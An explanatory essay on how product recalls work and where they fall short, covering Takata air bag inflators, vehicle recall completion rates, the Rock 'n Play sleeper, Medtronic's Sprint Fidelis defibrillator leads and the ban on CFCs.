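An air bag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second. A solid propellant produces the gas by burning inside a steel canister called an inflator. Takata based its main propellant on ammonium nitrate, better known as a fertiliser, and pressed it into tablets and wafers. An undamaged wafer burns from the outside inwards, so the designer can match the flow of gas to the size of the vents and keep the pressure within what the steel can withstand.

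Ammonium nitrate also had a weakness, which was that it dissolves very easily in water. The propellant chemist Harold Blomquist reviewed the laboratory evidence for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. His *Expert Report of Harold R. Blomquist, Ph.D* explains that humid air slowly seeps past the inflator's seals. For the first few years, the booster, a second propellant that lights the main charge, absorbs most of the moisture. Once the booster is more than about 2% water by weight, the main charge absorbs water faster. In a car parked in hot sun, the booster also releases some of the water it has collected.

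Damage can start when water makes up only 0.1% to 0.2% of the main charge. Daily warming and cooling then merges small ammonium nitrate crystals into larger ones, leaving pores and channels between them. If the car crashes, the porous wafer burns all at once instead of layer by layer. The pressure jumps, the canister bursts, and steel fragments fly at the people in the front seats.

Blomquist estimated that the inflators became dangerous six to 25 years after manufacture, depending on the climate and the car. The *Takata Inflator Rupture Root Cause Summary Report* (2016), which the rocket company Orbital ATK prepared for ten carmakers, gives test results for used inflators from a single car model in Florida. Of the 645 inflators from Broward County, in the humid south, 55 failed (8.5%), compared with three of the 192 from Duval County, in the north (1.6%). Failure rates also varied by car.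 One type of inflator failed in 2.9% of tests when it came from one model, and in none of 9,264 tests when it came from another. Nobody could tell which inflators on the road had become dangerous, so carmakers had to treat every unit of the same design as defective.

Testing before sale missed the problem partly because the ageing test removed the water that causes the damage. Engineers imitated ageing by repeatedly heating and chilling the inflators. The heat dried out the propellant, and the very cold air held too little moisture to replace the lost water. The inflators that later burst from this damage had also all passed a leak test at the factory.

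### What Takata knew and how the recall grew

Takata had other evidence of danger and hid it. According to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, the company admitted in January 2017 that it had known since about 2000 that some of its ammonium nitrate inflators ruptured in tests, and had given carmakers false data to conceal this. Executives discussed the falsification in emails, and the company disciplined nobody for it until 2015. Minority staff on a US Senate committee found that Takata was still altering test data in 2010, after two recalls and two deaths (quoted in New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016). Of the $1 billion penalty, $850 million was for the carmakers' costs and $125 million was for people injured by the air bags.

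It is less clear that Takata understood the slow damage so early. Blomquist distinguishes inflators with manufacturing faults, which came from the first years of production, from those that Takata made as intended but that decayed with age. When he wrote in 2016, no inflator of the second kind had ruptured sooner than about seven and a half years after manufacture, so no one could have seen such a rupture on the road in 2000. But if Takata had reported its test results honestly, carmakers would have had reason to distrust the propellant from the start.

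The carmakers were victims of the fraud, though they had some warning. Honda, Takata's biggest customer, learned in 2004 that an inflator had ruptured in an Accord in Alabama, but treated it as an isolated case. Its first recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars because engineers blamed a few bad batches. Honda widened the recall repeatedly as inflators outside those batches ruptured. For several months NHTSA let carmakers limit some recalls to the most humid parts of the country, but in November 2014 it demanded that they extend them nationwide. Takata replied that a wider recall could lead to more deaths by worsening the shortage of replacement parts (Insurance Journal, 2014). The argument served Takata's interests but had some merit, since carmakers had repaired only about 6% of the recalled vehicles and a part installed in a car in Minnesota was unavailable for an older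 one in Miami.

NHTSA put the number of inflators under recall at 23.4 million in October 2015. The number had reached 43 million by November 2017, when Claims Journal's *Unrepaired Takata Airbags Remain in Two-Thirds of U.S. Vehicles* (2017) reported that 25 million still had to be replaced. Two years later it was about 56 million, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020). It is now 67 million, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. Confirmed American deaths rose from four in November 2014 to 28 in February 2026, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of that month, which also lists at least 400 reported injuries. Most of the known deaths were therefore confirmed after the recall went nationwide, although some may have occurred earlier.

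### Rationing parts and finding owners

Takata and its competitors could not make tens of millions of inflators at once. In November 2015 NHTSA took charge of the supply of parts, which it had never done before in a recall, and sorted vehicles into groups by age and by exposure to heat and humidity. The oldest cars in the hottest, most humid places came first. Nearly new cars could safely wait, because an inflator takes at least six years to become dangerous. For the same reason, some dealers fitted new inflators of the old type as a stopgap. These made the car much safer for several years, but dealers would have to replace them later.

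Waiting for parts probably reduced the number of repairs. In NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), recalls with a remedy ready within 60 days had a completion rate of roughly 80%, compared with roughly 50% for those whose owners waited a year. Other factors may explain some of this gap, since the slow recalls include Takata's, which were huge and involved old cars. Still, a driver who calls a dealer, learns that there are no parts, and then drives for a year without incident has little reason to respond to the next letter.

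NHTSA calculates the completion rate as follows:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach)

A vehicle that a dealer inspects and finds sound counts as remedied. In January 2024 the completion rate for the Takata recalls was almost 80%, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This figure depends a good deal on how many vehicles carmakers subtract from the total as unreachable. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) notes that carmakers classed up to 30% of vehicles in the Takata recalls as unreachable, and that they sometimes apply this label by mistake. Suppose a carmaker recalls 100 cars, classes 30 as unreachable and repairs 56. Its completion rate is 56/70, or 80%. If ten of the 30 are still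 on the road, the true rate is 56/80, or 70%.

Reaching even 80% took exceptional effort. In an ordinary recall, the law requires the maker to send each owner a first-class letter. In the Takata recalls, carmakers contacted owners at least once a month by post, telephone, email and social media, and offered loan cars, towing and repairs at the owner's home. Researchers for the independent monitor NHTSA appointed found that many owners misunderstood the letters. Some thought the air bag might only fail to inflate, and others thought a seat belt would protect them. Words such as "kill" and "explode" prompted more owners to act than "defective" did.

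Several carmakers also tried sending the message through someone else. NHTSA collected their results:

| What carmakers tried | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Letters from state motor vehicle departments | Two to three times the repair rate from makers' letters alone |
| Emails to about 37,000 holders of Virginia toll accounts | Eight to ten times the completion rate from other outreach |
| Messages under the joint name of a carmaker and an insurer | Completion rate 350% higher than from the maker's usual messages |
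| Payments to independent garages that refer owners to a dealer | Almost double the completion rate without payment |
| Repairs on site at a car auction house | About 90% of the cars with open recalls repaired |

Most of these figures come from small trials that the carmakers ran themselves. A multiple also means little without the starting rate, since eight times a response rate of 0.5% is only 4%. But the trials consistently suggest that people take more notice of an organisation they already deal with than of a manufacturer they never bought anything from.

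Immediate danger also led more owners to get repairs. Some 2001–2003 Hondas had early inflators that burst in up to half of NHTSA's tests, and by late 2018 NHTSA had recorded a 96% repair rate for these vehicles. For 2006 Ford Rangers under a warning not to drive, the rate rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018.

More than 4.8 million vehicles with defective Takata inflators are still on American roads, down from 6 million two years earlier, according to a count by the vehicle-history company CARFAX reported in the trade newsletter Car Dealership Guy. In February 2026 the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram told the owners of its last 225,000 unrepaired vehicles to stop driving them. The inflators in these cars are more dangerous now than they have ever been because they continue to decay.

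Later Takata inflators contain a drying agent, and none of the 28 deaths involved one. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota nevertheless recalled about 1.6 million vehicles with these inflators, after tests and computer models showed early signs of decay. None of the inflators in those vehicles had ruptured, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). The carmakers had learned what to look for and acted before anyone was hurt, which had not happened in any earlier Takata recall. Toyota does not expect to have replacement parts until early 2027.

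Recall searches can miss defective parts installed after a car leaves the factory. In 2026, NHTSA warned about other defective inflators, unconnected with Takata, that garages had installed as replacements. News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026) links them to 11 deaths. An owner who searches by the car's identification number may see no recall, because the number is tied to the original parts, not to those a garage installed after a crash.

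### Why a third of recalled cars go unrepaired

Ordinary recalls get less effort than Takata's and mostly have lower completion rates. GAO cites NHTSA's finding that owners brought in 69% of the passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 within 15 months of a remedy becoming available. That was higher than the 60% that NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021) gives for 2014 to 2018 as a whole. The agency's latest average, for 2012 to 2022, is 65.8%. Large recalls lower these figures. Dealers repaired 67% of the vehicles recalled from 2010 to 2014, but the average completion rate per recall, counting large and small recalls equally, was 81%.

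Recall completion rates depend most on the age of the car. In NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates Report* (2017), the rate averaged 80% for vehicles one to three years old and 56% for those six to ten years old. The exact effect is uncertain because a carmaker reports one total for each recall, even if it spans ten model years. Older cars are harder to reach because they change hands and go to independent garages, while new cars go back for warranty servicing to the dealer, who knows who bought them. One carmaker found that around 45% of owners with open recalls might not be getting its notices, and a team going door to door found nearly half of the registration details wrong.

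Owners who do get the letter may still put it aside. In a 2018 survey for the Takata monitor, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason for not having the repair done, and only half would travel ten miles for it. The repair is free, but a day without the car may cost the owner money, especially someone who drives to work or carries tools in a van. Old cars tend to belong to poorer people, so the owners whose cars most need the repair are often those who would find it hardest to go without one.

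It is harder to say how much the danger itself influences owners. GAO concluded from published research and interviews that owners are more likely to respond to a defect they think is dangerous. But in NHTSA's statistical model, which draws on 3,297 recalls, words such as "death" or "fire" in the description of the risk did little to help predict completion. The model uses only the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the wait for a remedy. This is weak evidence that owners ignore danger, since such words also appear in minor recalls. NHTSA gives the example of a label with the wrong tyre pressure, which could in theory lead to a crash.

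Federal law does not require American owners to repair a recalled car, and NHTSA cannot make them. Dealers may not sell a new car with an open recall, and rental companies may not rent out a car with one, but a dealer can legally sell a used car with a defective air bag. Some other governments are stricter. Germany can withdraw a car's registration. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. The gap between the Australian and American completion rates is wide, though part of it may come from counting missing cars differently.

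California refuses to renew the registration of a car with an unrepaired emissions recall but has no such rule for air bags. On December 1, 2026, the trustee of a fund for Takata's victims asked officials in all US states and territories to require recall repairs when owners renew a registration, have a car inspected or transfer it, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*. NHTSA is wary of such rules because they would fall hardest on poorer households and on people with no other way to get around. A family with one car and no bus service would be harmed by losing its car for a month while a part is on order. Germany partly addresses this problem by making manufacturers confirm that parts are available before a recall begins.

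### Whether recalls prevent accidents

A recall's completion rate doesn't show whether the repairs made cars safer. The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva (2011) tested this in *Do Vehicle Recalls Reduce the Number of Accidents?* American accident data cover different drivers each year, so they could not follow individual drivers before and after a recall. Instead, they grouped drivers by vehicle model, followed each model over time (a method called a synthetic panel), and matched the models to recall records. A 10% increase in a model's recall rate was associated with a 0.78% to 1.6% fall in its accidents. Models with higher repair completion rates also had fewer accidents in the years after a recall.

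The second result suggests that repairs, and not just publicity, reduced accidents. But the effect looks surprisingly large. When American investigators examined a national sample of crashes in the mid-2000s, they identified the vehicle as the critical reason in only about 2% of them. Fixing defects alone could hardly prevent so many accidents. Drivers may also take more care, or drive less, after hearing that their car has a fault, and people who respond promptly to recall letters may be more careful drivers anyway. So although the study is good evidence that recalls help, it is weaker evidence of how much they help.

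### Repairs over the air

Carmakers can fix many faults in a modern car's software by sending an update over a wireless connection. NHTSA officials told GAO that such recalls have very high completion rates because the owner has to do almost nothing. They were still a small but growing share of all recalls. The carmaker doesn't need a postal address, the owner doesn't miss a day of work, and a fifteen-year-old car with a connection is as easy to reach as a new one. (The developer of a hosted AI model has even more control, since it can roll the model back for every user at once.) A mechanic still has to replace defective hardware such as a Takata inflator, but a growing number of new cars can help by displaying recall notices on the dashboard.

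A high completion rate does not guarantee that a recall has fixed the fault. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it sent the fix as an over-the-air software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, after at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received it. Part of the fix took effect only if the owner switched it on, and the driver could easily switch it off.

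A company also cannot send an update it has not yet written. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, announced two safety recalls in November 2026. Carscoops (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that one of them had no fix yet. Waymo knows where all its taxis are and can order any of them off the road, so it can easily carry out the first few steps of a recall. Without a fix, it can still limit where the cars go. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide the same month after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Rides on city streets continued. A private owner who learns of a fault with no remedy must either park the car or drive it as it is.

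### The Rock 'n Play

Nursery goods have no register of owners as cars do, and people buy them in shops, receive them as presents and pass them on to friends. In 2009 Fisher-Price, part of the American toy company Mattel, introduced the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, a padded fabric seat on a rocking frame that held a baby at an angle of about 30 degrees. Parents valued it because babies slept in it, but paediatricians recommend a firm, flat surface for sleep. On a slope, a young baby's head can fall forward and close the airway, and an older baby who rolls over may be too weak to lift its face out of the padding. Canada's regulator would not let the company market the product for sleep, so Fisher-Price sold it there as a seat.

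On April 5, 2019, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and Fisher-Price warned parents to stop using the sleeper once a baby could roll over, and mentioned ten deaths since 2015. Three days later, the magazine Consumer Reports linked 32 deaths to it. On April 12, the company recalled all 4.7 million sleepers. People who had bought one in the previous six months could get a full refund, but most others could get only a voucher.

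The CPSC and Fisher-Price announced the recall again in January 2023, after reports of about 70 more deaths had brought the total to about 100. At least eight of these babies died after the original recall. Most of the others seem to have died before it, in cases that came to light only later. Fisher-Price said that in some cases it could not confirm the circumstances or even that the product was a Rock 'n Play. The late reports show that harm went unnoticed while the product was on sale. The eight or more deaths after the recall are the clearest measure of the harm it failed to prevent.

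Some of the sleepers stayed in use at child care centres, where staff might have been expected to know about the recall. In the summer after it, the consumer groups US PIRG Education Fund and Kids In Danger surveyed centres and found that about one in ten still had a recalled inclined sleeper. Other sleepers were offered for sale online. American law forbids the sale of recalled goods, including second-hand ones, but a parent selling a used sleeper may not know this, and a marketplace with millions of listings will not catch every one.

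Removing one company's product also left the design on the market. In 2019 the biomechanics researcher Erin Mannen, whom the CPSC had commissioned to test inclined sleepers, found that none of those she examined was safe for infant sleep. The agency adopted a rule in 2021 that limits the slope of infant sleep products to 10 degrees. Congress went further with the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which since November 2022 has banned the sale of steeper sleepers for babies up to a year old, regardless of when the sleepers were made.

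### What a low correction rate means

For consumer products other than vehicles, the usual measure is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that are refunded, replaced or repaired. At a workshop in 2017, CPSC staff reported an overall rate of 65% across 865 cases. That is close to the figure for cars, but it includes stock still held by shops and warehouses, which is easy to recover. For products already in consumers' hands, the rate was about 6%. If shops and warehouses returned everything and households returned 6%, an overall rate of 65% would mean that households held only about 37% of the recalled units. The overall rate therefore mostly reflects how early the maker acted, and a company that recalls a product in its first week on sale can have a high rate without recovering any units from consumers.

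Kids In Danger puts the correction rate for children's products at 22%, which is better than 6%, although the two figures cover different recalls. The group's founders are the parents of Danny Keysar, a toddler who died in 1998 when a portable crib collapsed at his child minder's home in Chicago. The maker had recalled the crib five years earlier, but neither Danny's parents nor the child minder knew. Since 2010 a law named after Danny has required makers of cribs, high chairs and similar goods to include a postage-paid registration card. The card lets a company contact buyers directly if they fill it in and do not later give the product away.

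Companies and some safety officials reply that low correction rates understate success, because many owners simply throw the product away. This is plausible for cheap goods. Few people will write to a manufacturer for a refund on a plastic toy when they can throw it away, and a discarded toy harms no one. Many recalled units were also broken or discarded before the recall began, but they still count in the total used to calculate the rate. NHTSA subtracts scrapped cars from that total, but no one reports discarded household products to the CPSC.

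Fisher-Price sold 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers over about ten years, or roughly 470,000 a year. If each baby used one for five months, only about 200,000 would have been in first use at any time. A correction rate of 5% could have covered every baby in immediate danger or none of them, because the rate does not show which owners responded. Stored sleepers were harmless in April 2019, but many of the parents who had put one away later had another baby or a pregnant friend who could use it.

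The reply is a fair criticism of the statistic, but it does not show that recalls work, because the current figures do not distinguish a product that was thrown away from one still beside a bed. Companies could find out by asking a sample of buyers what they did with the product. Where they have no list of buyers, they could at least count the injuries that happen after the recall.

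## Implants: recalled defibrillator leads inside patients

On October 15, 2007, Medtronic, an American maker of medical devices, recalled its Sprint Fidelis leads, thin wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Medtronic had less trouble reaching the people affected than the makers of recalled cars and baby sleepers, who often could not find the owners. It could write to the doctors who had implanted the leads and, a week later, to the patients, but the doctors could not safely remove most of the leads. About 37,000 were still in use in April 2024, according to an update to Medtronic's *Potential Conductor Wire Fracture* (2007).

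### How a broken lead causes harm

Doctors implant defibrillators in people at risk of sudden cardiac arrest. The generator, a sealed case containing a battery and a small computer, usually sits under the skin below the collarbone. A lead runs from it through a vein into the heart. Some of the conductors inside the lead carry the heart's signals to the generator and return small pulses that pace the heart if it beats too slowly. Another carries the strong shock that can stop a lethal rhythm.

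Medtronic's letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reported that about 90% of the fractures the company had confirmed by the time of the recall were in the pacing and sensing conductors. The broken ends touch and separate as the patient moves, which creates electrical noise that the generator can mistake for a dangerously fast heartbeat. It then shocks a patient who is awake and whose heart is beating normally, and may do so repeatedly while the noise lasts. It may also stop pacing a heart that needs help, because it counts the noise as beats. The other 10% of fractures were mostly in the high-voltage conductor. In that case the generator may detect a cardiac arrest but be unable to deliver the shock.

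In *Protecting Patients from Defective Medical Devices*, Maisel (2009) told a Senate committee about his patient Sidney Engler, a Second World War veteran. In August 2008, ten months after the recall, Engler pulled his shirt over his head and the lead broke. He had a cardiac arrest in front of his wife and received many needless shocks. An ambulance crew saved him, but a year later he had not fully recovered.

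### How the lead reached patients

Sprint Fidelis was about 2.2 mm thick, half a millimetre thinner than Medtronic's existing Sprint Quattro lead. Doctors found thin leads easier to implant and hoped they would cause fewer clots in the vein. Sprint Fidelis soon became the company's best-selling defibrillator lead (NEJM Clinician, *ICD lead recall frightens patients, physicians alike*, 2007).

The FDA puts new defibrillators through its strictest review, premarket approval, but a company that modifies an approved device can apply for a supplement to the original approval. Between 1979 and 2012 the agency approved 77 heart implants through original applications and 5,829 supplements, according to Harvard Medical School's *New study by HMS student evaluates FDA approval of cardiac devices*. More than a third of the supplements changed the design or materials, and the FDA did not ask for new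 clinical data for most of those. Sprint Fidelis reached the market as a supplement in 2004, and Maisel testified that the agency had no data from human trials of it.

A small trial might not have helped much. Medtronic later expected about 1% of the leads to fracture in a year, so a one-year trial with 300 patients would have produced only about three fractures. (Medtronic's next thin lead, OmniaSecure, went through its own premarket application, which the FDA approved in April 2025.)

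Doctors at the Minneapolis Heart Institute noticed the problem in their own patients. In *Early failure of a small-diameter high-voltage implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead*, they described six failures among 583 Sprint Fidelis leads, 4 to 23 months after implantation. The failure rate was significantly higher than among their 285 patients with Sprint Quattro leads. They then searched the FDA's database of device problems and found reports on 679 Sprint Fidelis leads. Medtronic had examined 125 of those leads and found fractures in 62.

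In March 2007 Medtronic warned doctors about fractures in an unusual place on its Sprint Fidelis lead, but pointed to variations in how they implanted it. By October, when surgeons had implanted about 268,000 of the leads, the company had confirmed 665 fractures and identified five deaths to which a fracture might have contributed. In its follow-up data, 2.3% of Sprint Fidelis leads had failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9% of Sprint Quattro leads. The difference was not yet statistically significant, so the company can claim it acted before its figures were conclusive. But reports of fractures had begun within months of the launch, according to Maisel, and FDA inspectors later criticised how the company had investigated them.

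### Why the recall left the leads in place

The FDA classed Medtronic's action as a recall and explained to patients, in *Medtronic Recalls Sprint Fidelis Cardiac Leads*, that recalling an implant does not always mean removing it. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, noted in its *Medical device alert* that the company was taking back only the leads that had not yet been implanted. Patients could stop taking rofecoxib overnight, but people with a Sprint Fidelis lead relied on it to save their lives, and scar tissue had grown around it. Once a product is built into something vital, a recall can stop new installations but can usually only manage the risk from existing ones.

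To extract a lead, a doctor slides a sheath along it and frees it from the scar tissue, sometimes with a laser. This can tear the vein, a heart valve or the heart itself, and the patient may need emergency surgery. Medtronic (2007) compared published rates of major complications, meaning death or significant surgery, of 1.4% to 7.3% with the five reported deaths among 268,000 implants, or 0.0018%. This comparison makes extraction look worse than it should, because most patients survive the complications and the five deaths are only those that were reported. Doctors rarely check the defibrillator after a patient with severe heart disease dies.

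Providência, Kramer and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies in *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance* and found that 2.23% of the recalled Sprint Fidelis leads failed each year, compared with 0.29% to 0.45% for three types of lead that were never recalled. The failure rate also seems to rise as the lead ages. At 11 Canadian centres, 5.3% of Fidelis leads had failed after three years, 10.6% after four and 16.8% after five, according to *Clinical predictors of Fidelis lead failure* (2012). So about 7% of the leads still working after four years failed in the fifth. Medtronic's remote monitoring network recorded a lower cumulative failure rate after five years, 9.1%.

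Few of these failures are fatal. In *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, Bracke and van Gelder (2015) write that a silent failure kills only if the patient then has an arrest that a working defibrillator would have stopped. About 2% to 3% of these patients have such an arrest each year. If 3% of leads fail each year and every failure goes unnoticed for a full year, the risk of death is at most 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09% a year. Most failures are detected sooner, so Bracke and van Gelder put the risk below 0.1%.

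Suppose a patient has a working lead and five years until the generator needs replacing. The chance of a fracture in that time is about 5 × 2.2%, or 11%, and the risk of dying from it is at most 5 × 0.1%, or 0.5%. If the lead breaks, doctors may have to extract it anyway. Call the risk of a major complication from extraction r, and assume it stays the same over the five years:

risk if the lead stays in = 0.5% + 11% × r

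risk if doctors extract it now = r

If r is 4%, near the middle of the published range, leaving the lead in carries a risk of about 0.9%, less than a quarter of the risk of removing it. The two risks are equal when r is about 0.56%, so extraction is safer only if it goes badly wrong in fewer than one patient in 180. If 6% of leads break each year, roughly the Canadian rate in the fourth and fifth years, the break-even point rises to about 1.2%. The calculation omits the risk of putting in a new lead, which makes extraction look better than it is, and the pain of needless shocks, which makes leaving the lead in look better than it is.

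Some hospitals may not be able to extract leads as safely as busy centres do. Maytin, Love and colleagues (2010), in *Multicenter Experience With Extraction of the Sprint Fidelis Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead*, reported no major complications or deaths among 348 patients at five busy centres. By the rule of three, the true rate of major complications could still be as high as 0.9%. The leads had also been in place for only about two years on average, so there was less scar tissue than around older leads. In a Canadian series that Bracke and van Gelder cite, 8.1% of patients had major complications and one died.

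Results from ordinary practice look worse. In *Comparative outcomes of Riata and Fidelis lead management strategies*, Zeitler, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a national American registry to study patients whose recalled leads still worked when their generators were replaced. (Riata was another company's recalled lead.) Of the 414 patients whose leads doctors extracted, 10.1% had complications in hospital and 4.3% died. Among those who kept their old lead, the figures were 0.22% and 0.07%. The extraction patients were younger and had fewer other illnesses, so frailty does not easily explain the gap, though doctors may have had reasons for extraction that the registry did not record.

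Judged by deaths alone, extraction at the best centres comes closer to being as safe as leaving the lead in. Bracke and van Gelder describe one centre that had one death in 308 Sprint Fidelis extractions (0.3%). That is below 0.5%, the upper bound on the risk of death from leaving the lead in for five years, but the true risk of leaving it in is probably well below that bound.

Doctors had already learned from the earlier recall of the Accufix pacemaker lead that removal could be the greater danger. A wire inside the lead could break and injure the heart, but attempts to remove the leads caused more deaths than the wire did. Medtronic had an obvious interest in advising against routine replacement of working Sprint Fidelis leads, but the Minneapolis doctors had given that advice first. Some patients had their leads removed anyway. By March 2009, outside physicians advising the company had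 identified 13 deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor, and four of those were associated with extraction, according to Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis Lead Performance Update* (2009).

### Managing the leads that stayed

Medtronic first asked doctors to change the generators' settings, which they can do without surgery. The generator would act only after 18 of the last 24 beats were too fast, so a short burst of noise would not set off a shock. It would also sound an alarm if the lead's electrical resistance rose sharply, a common sign of a fracture. Medtronic (2008) told doctors that these measures gave only 49% of patients with a fracture more than two days' warning. The company calculated in *An Illustration of Impact of Current Patient Management Recommendations* that a clinic with 1,000 of these patients should expect nine fractures in the pacing and sensing conductors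 over the next year, four or five of them with little or no warning.

Later in 2008 Medtronic released new software, the Lead Integrity Alert, which doctors could load into about 93% of its implanted generators. The company expected it to give three days' warning to 76% of patients whose leads fractured. In a small comparison at the Minneapolis Heart Institute, needless shocks were the first sign of failure in 69% of the 26 patients without the software and 17% of the 23 who had it, according to Medtech Insight's *Research In Brief* (2010). The alert is a tone that sounds inside the patient's chest, and 32% of the patients whose alert went off did not hear it straight away.

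The software gives the patient time to reach a hospital, where doctors can switch off the shocks and plan an operation, but it cannot repair a broken wire.

### When to replace a lead

If a lead breaks and the patient still needs a defibrillator, doctors put in a new lead and either extract the old one or cap it and leave it there. Elgaard, Johansen and colleagues, in *Long-term follow-up of abandoned transvenous defibrillator leads*, traced 740 abandoned leads in Denmark and found that doctors had to extract only 8.8% of them over an average of 4.4 years, mostly because of infection. Supporters of early extraction reply that "a lead will never be easier to extract than it is today", a line from a 2017 expert consensus that accepts both options. *Extraction of non-infected redundant pacing and defibrillator leads* notes that no randomised trial has compared the two options.

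A generator change is a harder case. The surgeon has to operate anyway when the battery runs down after some years, so adding a new lead then brings less extra risk than a separate operation would. The extra risk is still considerable. In one study that Bracke and van Gelder cite, 12.7% of patients had major complications when surgeons added a lead, compared with 4.9% when they changed only the generator. But *Generator exchange is associated with an increased rate of Sprint Fidelis lead failure* (Lovelock, Patel and colleagues, 2012) found that the old leads failed more often after a generator change, perhaps because surgeons disturb them. The Canadian researchers thought doctors should strongly consider replacing the lead at this point, and Bracke and van Gelder agreed.

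Later evidence weakened their case. In *Management and long-term outcomes associated with recalled implantable cardioverter-defibrillator leads* (2020), only 14 of 175 Sprint Fidelis leads failed after a generator change, and the researchers suggested that leaving working leads alone may be prudent. Most American doctors seem to have done so, since about 94% of the patients in Zeitler and colleagues' registry study kept their old lead.

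The best reason to extract a recalled lead before it breaks is that the patient is young. A young patient may need a defibrillator for decades, and the leads fail more often in younger people, in women and in people with hereditary heart disease, according to Medical Xpress' *Recalled ICD leads fail in women, youths most often* (2011). Extraction also gets harder as the lead ages. Suppose 6% of leads break each year, and the risk of a major complication from extraction is 1.5% at a skilled centre now but will be 4% by the time the lead breaks. Over ten years, the chance of a fracture is 46%, and the risk of dying from one is at most about 1.8%. Leaving the lead in therefore carries a combined risk of up to 3.6% (1.8% + 46% × 4%), more than twice the risk of extracting it now. The case for early extraction is weaker for an 80-year-old with several other illnesses, because an operation is riskier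 and the lead has fewer years in which to break.

### What long-term follow-up found

Leaving most of the recalled leads in place does not seem to have caused many deaths, at least in the early years. *Impact of implanted recalled sprint Fidelis lead on patient mortality* (2011) compared 1,030 patients who had Sprint Fidelis leads with 1,641 who had Sprint Quattro leads. Doctors had electively removed working leads from only 5.1% of the Sprint Fidelis group. Four years after implantation, 80.7% of that group were alive, compared with 83.9% of the Sprint Quattro group, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences in the patients' health. None of the 85 Sprint Fidelis failures was associated with a death. But average follow-up was less than three years, so the study ended before most of the fractures would have happened.

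In its 2024 update, Medtronic estimates that only 63.5% of the leads survive for 15 years, a failure rate of about 3% a year. The company has confirmed 7,329 fractures and similar failures among the 279,500 leads it now believes doctors implanted. These confirmed failures make up less than 3% of the total, partly because many patients died or had the lead replaced before it broke, and partly because doctors do not return every broken lead. Medtronic still recommends leaving working leads in place.

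## Chemicals that persist: the ban on chlorofluorocarbons

Nobody can remove a gas that has mixed into the whole atmosphere, whereas surgeons can remove a recalled heart lead, at some risk to the patient. Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The chlorine in these gases thins the ozone layer in the upper atmosphere, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987 and later banned nearly all uses of them. In September 2026, the ozone hole that opens over Antarctica each spring still reached 27.1 million square kilometres, about 90% of the largest area on record, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere. Unusual weather made the hole that large, but much of the chlorine that caused it came from products made decades ago.

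### Why CFCs looked safe

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, looked for a safer gas and settled on CFC-12. His team tested it on guinea pigs. In 1930 he inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

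The tests gave the right answer for anyone standing next to a leaking refrigerator, and CFCs probably saved many lives. But CFCs are harmless to breathe because their molecules react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and rain does not wash them out. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom (Cl). The atom then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

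Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it binds into a less reactive compound. Ozone loss is much greater over Antarctica, where a ring of winter winds traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the less reactive compounds back into forms that destroy ozone once the spring sun returns. Tests on guinea pigs could not have revealed any of these reactions.

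### From a prediction to a treaty

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11 in the air far out over the Atlantic. The amounts suggested that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere, but he saw no conceivable hazard in it. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gas would end up and published their prediction of ozone loss in 1974. Nobody had yet measured any loss, and manufacturers dismissed the prediction as speculation. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but few other countries followed.

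The loss had probably begun long before. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* used climate models to estimate that scientists could first have detected it in 1957 if they had had today's instruments from 1950 onwards. They would have detected it in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone naturally varies little and a small decline stands out.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their research station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because none included reactions on cloud particles. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as suspect.

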